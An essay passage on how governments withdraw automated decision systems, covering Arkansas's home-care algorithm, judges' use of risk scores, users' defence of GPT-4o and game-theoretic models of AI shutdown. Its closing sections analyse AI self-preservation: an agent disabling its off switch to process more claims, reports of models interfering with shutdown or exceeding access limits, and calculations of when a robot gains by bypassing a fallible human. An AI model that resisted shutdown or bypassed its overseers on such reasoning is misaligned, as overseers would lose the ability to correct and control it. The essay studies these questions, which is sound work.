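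Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change, and he barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. Because he had faulted the procedure, the state could resume using the algorithm once it had repeated the procedure correctly. Australia could not have kept Robodebt this way, because the method itself was unlawful.

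The claimants' lawyers wanted nurses to make the decisions again, but the federal government, which paid about 70% of the programme's cost, would not allow it. In June 2018 an official at the federal Medicaid agency wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The Arkansas Department of Human Services said that the agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and that the older programmes had expired when ARChoices began. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the claimants, replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that the state had worded its question to the agency in a slanted way.

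The state had given up the legal arrangement under which nurses could make these decisions, and without an approved method it could not enrol anyone. Lost skill was probably not the main obstacle, because nurses had been making the decisions only two years earlier. By June, 870 applications were waiting, and by October almost 2,400 were. The ban protected people from cuts by the algorithm but left new applicants without care.

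The state then held five public hearings and adopted a new rule, and Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

| Period | What determined the hours of care |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Nurses' judgement |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | The RUGs algorithm |
| May to October 2018 | No approved method for new applicants, apart from a few days under an emergency rule |
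| October to December 2018 | The RUGs algorithm again |
| From January 2019 | A different assessment, which also used algorithms |

The lawsuit suspended the use of RUGs for nearly five months. The state retired the system after getting permission to use it again, and it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the decision to retire it.

The company Optum carried out the new assessments. RUGs had reduced people's hours, but the new system often removed people from the programme. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought both systems, says the new one found 30% of participants ineligible. The state's own figures, in Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments*, give a lower rate for existing participants, 17% of 2,431, and show that 33% of 1,207 new applicants were refused. These rates do not show how many refusals were wrong.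 De Liban (2019), in *ARChoices Update*, told supporters that most people qualified after Legal Aid helped them get a new assessment. However, people who call a lawyer are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

The state still wanted to save money after it stopped using RUGs. When some legislators complained about the new assessments, others reminded them that the legislature had told the department to find savings, according to the Arkansas Senate's *DHS to Review Denials of Assisted Living Services*.

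In 2023 the state paid $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three people whose care it had cut while their appeals were pending. Johnson and colleagues describe the payment as compensation for the first algorithm, but the suit began in May 2019, and the advocates' account links it to the second. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that the state also agreed to continue people's care automatically during an appeal. That change made a wrong decision easier to stop, although the assessment tool remained in use.

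### Why these cases do not give a rate

Critics won 60% of the campaigns in Johnson and colleagues' sample, but this does not mean that governments withdraw 60% of harmful algorithms. The researchers needed cases with plenty of public information, and they stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. The sample also excluded systems that nobody opposed. Redden and colleagues' sample cannot show how often governments withdraw systems either, because it included only systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned.

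Suppose a country runs 2,000 automated systems, and critics campaign against 50 of them and get 30 withdrawn. The campaigns succeed 60% of the time, but the country has withdrawn only 1.5% of its systems. If it ran only 200 systems, the same 30 withdrawals would be 15% of the total.

Both samples also miss quiet withdrawals, as when an agency lets a contract lapse without telling anyone. The timing of the search may also have affected which cases were found. Redden and colleagues collected cases in the summer of 2020, during large American protests over policing, and 32 of their 61 systems were in policing and law.

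The lists of reasons have a similar weakness. Critical media investigations contributed to 24 of the 61 cancellations, or 39%. If journalists had also criticised 39% of the systems that survived, their criticism might have made no difference. Johnson and colleagues can compare abandoned algorithms with surviving ones, but all 40 algorithms had attracted a campaign, so the comparison cannot show what makes people object.

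A public register could show how often governments withdraw automated systems if it listed every system, recorded when each one started and stopped, and kept the entry after a withdrawal. Redden and colleagues recommend registers at every level of government. When they wrote, Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York published registers, and France was preparing one. But even a complete register would not show how much authority each system had in practice.

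### Judges who went back to their old habits

Some systems never gain much authority, so nobody needs to withdraw them. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The default was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money, but judges could overrule it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied data on more than a million criminal cases and found that judges set bail quite differently at first, then gradually returned to their previous habits.

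In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of this gain had disappeared by 2016. It adds that the law had meanwhile given judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations and that nobody monitored whether judges followed them.

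The effect on who left jail was smaller. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the change. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The increase was probably small partly because many people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

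Judges differ widely in how often they follow such scores. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% more than 70% of the time.

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores were just above or below the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid jail. The two groups were nearly alike, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

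The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail received one. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The scores did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. The version that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 again reported no detectable gain in public safety.

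Judges often had a reason to disagree with the score. It rated young people as high risk because they reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the probability of jail or prison for young defendants, relative to older ones, would have risen by 15 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges knew something about each case themselves and only partly shared the aims built into the score, so they had good reason to keep real authority, a choice Arkansas had taken away from its nurses.

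These results suggest that people do not always come to accept a computer's advice. But judges who often disagree with a system are not necessarily supervising it well. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score. In Kentucky, the extra releases meant that more people missed court dates or committed crimes before trial.

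### Who decided afterwards

The most common factor in the withdrawals Redden and colleagues studied was the government's own doubt that the system was effective. When a system was already in use, an official review or a legal challenge often led to its withdrawal, usually after criticism in the press. The Arkansas case shows that a court victory against a system may not last if the ruling concerns only procedure and the government still wants the system.

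Withdrawing a system was also easier when officials had another way of deciding ready. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped British school exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed. After students protested, the exam boards cancelled every grade the algorithm had set and used the teachers' assessments instead. Because the boards already had those assessments, they could return the decision to people in one step and correct past results too.

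In Arkansas one assessment system replaced another, much as other companies' models replaced Claude at the Pentagon. Kentucky's judges had kept the power to decide all along. The two surveys count cancelled systems but not what replaced them, so they do not show how often people went back to making the decisions themselves.

Arkansas has since planned to return a related decision to nurses. *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Arkansas Department of Human Services, 2025) proposed rules for a separate Medicaid service that also helps people with daily tasks. From April 2026, registered nurses would assess people's needs, replacing a single contractor that used a single assessment tool. Each person's primary care provider would sign a prescription for the help. ARChoices would keep its existing assessment. The department expected the changes together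 to save about $6.2 million a year.

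## What changes when the delegate has no interests of its own

The algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas gained nothing by doing so. State and federal officials wanted automated assessments for reasons of their own. Public-choice theory mainly uses people's interests to explain why powers last, and its founders assumed that the delegates would be human officials. Software has no career, budget or pension to protect. Most of the obstacles to revocation remain, however, because they come from other people's interests or do not depend on anyone's interests.

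### Whose interests keep a power in place

| Why a power persists | Whose interests it depends on | Does it still apply to software? |
|---|---|---|
| A bureau seeks a larger budget (Niskanen) | The delegate's | Only through the vendor or the office that runs the software |
| Small groups have a lot to lose (Olson) | Those who receive the benefits | Yes |
| Buyers have paid for a privilege (Tullock) | Those who bought it | Yes |
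| Voters cannot tell whether they would gain | The voters' | Yes |
| Rival states alarm each other | The rival governments' | Yes |
| Staff lose the skill to do the work | Nobody's | Yes |

Only Niskanen's theory needs a delegate that wants something. A program does not want a larger budget, but the company that sells it may, and the company usually knows better than its customer what the work costs. It can also profit from the customer's dependence. In the benefits office from the opening example, the reversal cost rises from 5 on the day of installation to 37 four years later. If no other supplier can take over, the company could add only 5 to the price at the start, but almost 37 after four years, before the office would save money by leaving.

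A vendor therefore has a reason to make leaving more expensive, for instance by storing records in a format that only its own software can read. Managers inside the office also have an interest in keeping the program, because removing it would require those who recommended it to admit a mistake and those who cut the payroll to ask for the money back.

### Dependence without a motive

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) analyses delegation to AI with principal-agent theory, which studies how people can control a delegate who knows more than they do. The standard theory assumes that the delegate is self-interested and will shirk if he can. An AI system has no such motive, but its output can still depart from what the government wants because of biased training data, mistakes in the model or a badly defined objective. As the government cuts the staff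 who used to do the work, it becomes less able to do without the system, even if nobody intended this. The paper attributes the loss of control to this dependence and to the systems' complexity and opacity, not to self-interest on the AI's part.

A manager can offer a lazy contractor a bonus or threaten to end his contract. Neither will improve a program with a badly defined objective. Somebody has to find and correct the fault, which takes expertise that a dependent government has lost.

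Wuttke and colleagues also tested how people react to such dependence. They analysed answers from 1,198 of the 1,201 people in Britain they recruited through an online panel. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description came in one of three versions, chosen at random: officials did the work, AI did it faster and more cheaply, or AI did so but with a serious drawback. In the tax description, the dependency drawback was that the authority had laid off many of its auditors. When the AI made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, nobody left had the expertise to find out why.

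| Description | Average sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI, with decisions that are hard to contest | 5.36 |
| AI, with decisions that nobody can explain | 5.43 |
| AI, with a government that depends on it | 5.43 |

The dependency description raised people's sense of losing control by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits, but fell below its starting point when they also read about any of the drawbacks.

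The scenarios were hypothetical, and the sample matched the British population only on sex, age and political affiliation. The dependency text also included explicit expert warnings of danger, so some alarm was to be expected. Because no version described a government that had become equally dependent on a human contractor, the experiment cannot show how much of the reaction was to AI.

Still, the pattern suggests a problem of timing, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". People who see only the benefits trust the government more, and they are likely to see only the benefits in the early years, when the government could still easily reverse the decision. Opposition would grow once people noticed the dependence, and by then reversal would be much harder.

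### How users came to defend GPT-4o

Software can acquire a constituency, people who gain from an arrangement and will defend it, without seeking one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

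In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on the model, often for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow", while others mourned it as a friend.

Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). This suggests that people objected partly to the way OpenAI withdrew the model, though a correlation between phrases in posts cannot establish why anyone protested. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they also cannot show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. But Olson's theory would predict that the protesters would be a small group with a lot to lose.

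The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but that newer models now offered similar qualities and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that business and education customers could use the model in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

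The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers but counted their choices as a share of all users. A petition to keep it gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. This time OpenAI retired the model anyway. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it later gave longer notice for some other models, with 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Users have continued to object to such changes. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that in November fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior.

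By October 2026, some of GPT-4o's defenders wanted more than access to the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run it. If OpenAI published them, it could never withdraw GPT-4o again because it would have no control over the copies.

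None of this required the model to have interests of its own. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that people may oppose the retirement of a model tuned to respond to their emotions. A company that trains a model to be pleasant may therefore unintentionally create defenders for it. But GPT-4o held no public authority, and few people would object to the removal of a program that denied them benefits. In government, the defenders are more likely to be staff who work with a system every day, like those who delayed Claude's removal from the Pentagon.

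### Removing software and removing officials

Software is in some ways easier to dismiss than people because it cannot strike, sue for unfair dismissal or claim severance pay. An office that dismissed 40 officials with severance of 15,000 each would have to pay 600,000, but it would owe a program nothing. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that firing and replacing tens of thousands of civil servants across the US government is a huge undertaking, while swapping one AI for another or changing its rules "would be much simpler".

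The Pentagon's experience only partly supports Schneier and Sanders. An official may be able to change a program's instructions in minutes, but replacing Claude took the department just over seven months. The company behind a system can also go to court, as Anthropic did. More importantly, Schneier and Sanders compare two kinds of replacement, but a government that wanted to return automated decisions to people would have to recruit and train many officials. Their argument implies that this would be slow and difficult.

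Software also lacks several of the limits on how long a person can hold power. An official eventually retires or dies, and somebody then has to decide who should have the power next. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its forerunner for 48 years, until his death in 1972, and Congress later limited directors to a single ten-year term. Nothing similar forces a decision about a program, and British post offices were still using the Horizon system 27 years after its introduction. Many AI models are used only briefly, but the company that owns a model chooses when to retire it and usually offers a newer one. The customer can accept the new model without reconsidering whether software should do the work.

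Some human delegates, like the Shin Bet's leaders with contact tracing, would rather not have the task. A program has no other duties and will not ask to be relieved.

People also compete for power. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that a constitution should set officials' ambitions against one another, so that each has a personal motive to resist the others' encroachments. A minister who covets a colleague's department has a reason to expose its failures. A program has no such motive to expose another program's failures, though competing vendors do. Their rivalry helps a government that wants a better system, but does little for one that wants to return decisions to officials, because the competitors want the contract for themselves.

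Finally, the threat of punishment can restrain a person but not a program. An official who abuses a power may lose her job, reputation or liberty. When software does harm, a government can punish only the people and companies responsible, and they may be hard to hold to account, as subpostmasters have found with Fujitsu.

### A delegate that never refuses

Software's instructions are easy to change, which benefits whoever is entitled to give them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than the constitution has. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches and orders, that checks every government memo against the president's wishes. The president could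 then have an "opinion" on thousands of matters he had never considered.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 officials to carry it out, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 comply is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2%. If software does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance that all of them comply is about 90%. In Zhengzhou, five officials were enough to turn bank depositors' health codes red, and the guards who enforced the codes had no reason to refuse because they did not know that the codes were false.

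Software can also make an existing law harsher without a vote. Rozenshtein points out that legislators set penalties assuming officials will overlook most minor offences. If officials catch one offence in 20 and the fine is 500, an offender pays an average of 25 per offence. A system that catches every offence raises that to 500.

A ruler may be able to take back authority from such a system much more easily than the public can. A president could change the instructions overnight, while citizens who objected would have to win an election, a lawsuit or a vote in the legislature. Wuttke and colleagues treat the public as the ultimate principal, on whose behalf officials delegate. When officials carry out the decisions, some may side with the public against a superior. Automation removes that possibility, however firmly the superior controls the software.

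Resistance by officials also has drawbacks. Civil servants can obstruct a government that voters chose, and Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. AI systems can also refuse orders, as Claude did with some government requests, but then a private company decides which orders the system will refuse. Rozenshtein mentions building legal limits into the models themselves, though he notes that researchers have not yet worked out what it means to train a model to follow the law.

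### Whether an AI system could have a reason to resist

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This challenges the assumption made so far that software does not care whether anyone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument, and Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, illustrates it with a robot on a simple errand: "you can’t fetch the coffee if you're dead".

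Suppose an AI agent's only objective is to process as many claims as possible. It can process 100 a day for ten days, but its operators plan to switch it off after five. It will process 500 claims if it complies and 900 if it spends one day disabling the switch. The agent could disable the switch for this reason alone, without fearing death or wishing to survive for its own sake. To do so, it would have to predict the shutdown, find a way to prevent it, and choose its actions by how well they serve the objective, none of which the software behind Robodebt could do.

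An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes the opposing view. It builds on work by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who call it a category error to think of large models as future self-motivated agents. They compare such models to libraries and languages, which let people use what others have written, and to markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations between people. A language model condenses patterns in a huge body of text. On this view, thinking the model has a will of its own is an old mistake, since people have long talked about markets and nations as if they had minds.

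In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a goal of staying on or confusion over conflicting instructions.

Farrell and his colleagues' view is persuasive about a model that only answers questions, but less reassuring about agents that companies train to complete long tasks with tools. OpenAI's long-running model got around limits on its access, which matters whether or not one calls its objective a motive. Even if Farrell and his colleagues are right about every AI system, taking decisions back could still be difficult. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions of their own either, and governments find both hard to dismantle.

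### The off-switch game

If a goal can give a system a reason to resist being switched off, a designer might try to choose one that gives it a reason to accept. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

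Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the action's true value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information that it lacks.

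The result depends on the human's choice having something to do with the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, it would tell the robot no more than a lightning strike would. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At an error rate of 40%, this equals 2 and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Above 40%, it does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery school alone and should not give the child an off switch.

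The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if she errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

In this example, waiting is better only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting even if she is perfect, and loses if she ever makes a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but the robot still has less reason to wait when the human errs more or when it is more certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other patterns of human error and also finds that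 the choice depends on how confident the robot is in its own judgement and in the human's.

This creates a difficulty for long delegations. Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases and an experienced official in 5%. Waiting for her decision is worth 8.5, compared with 8 for acting alone. If years of relying on the program raise her error rate to 15%, waiting is worth only 7.5. Her loss of practice would then give a program whose sole objective was to serve people a reason to bypass her.

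If the program's estimates are correct, bypassing her in that case also gives people better results. But the program may be overconfident. If it estimates a 99% chance that an action is good when the true chance is 60%, it will act without waiting for an official who errs 20% of the time. The average result will be 2, whereas waiting would have produced 4. The official cannot correct this overconfidence, because it leads the program to bypass her.

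*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system can also have a reason to avoid shutdown when it and the human each see only part of the facts. For example, a program might have a bank record showing that a claimant qualifies for a payment, while the official has only an old paper file and would refuse it. If the program is designed to serve the official's aims, it would do better to pay without asking her. In this case it could show her the record, but in harder cases she might not have time to read the evidence or be able to understand it.

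Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system that cannot tell good actions from bad ones is of little use. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a safe system should not cause its own shutdown and should work well when nobody wants to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its reason to wait but reduced its value to the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so they expect that as AI systems make more complex decisions, it will become harder to give them a reason to accept oversight.
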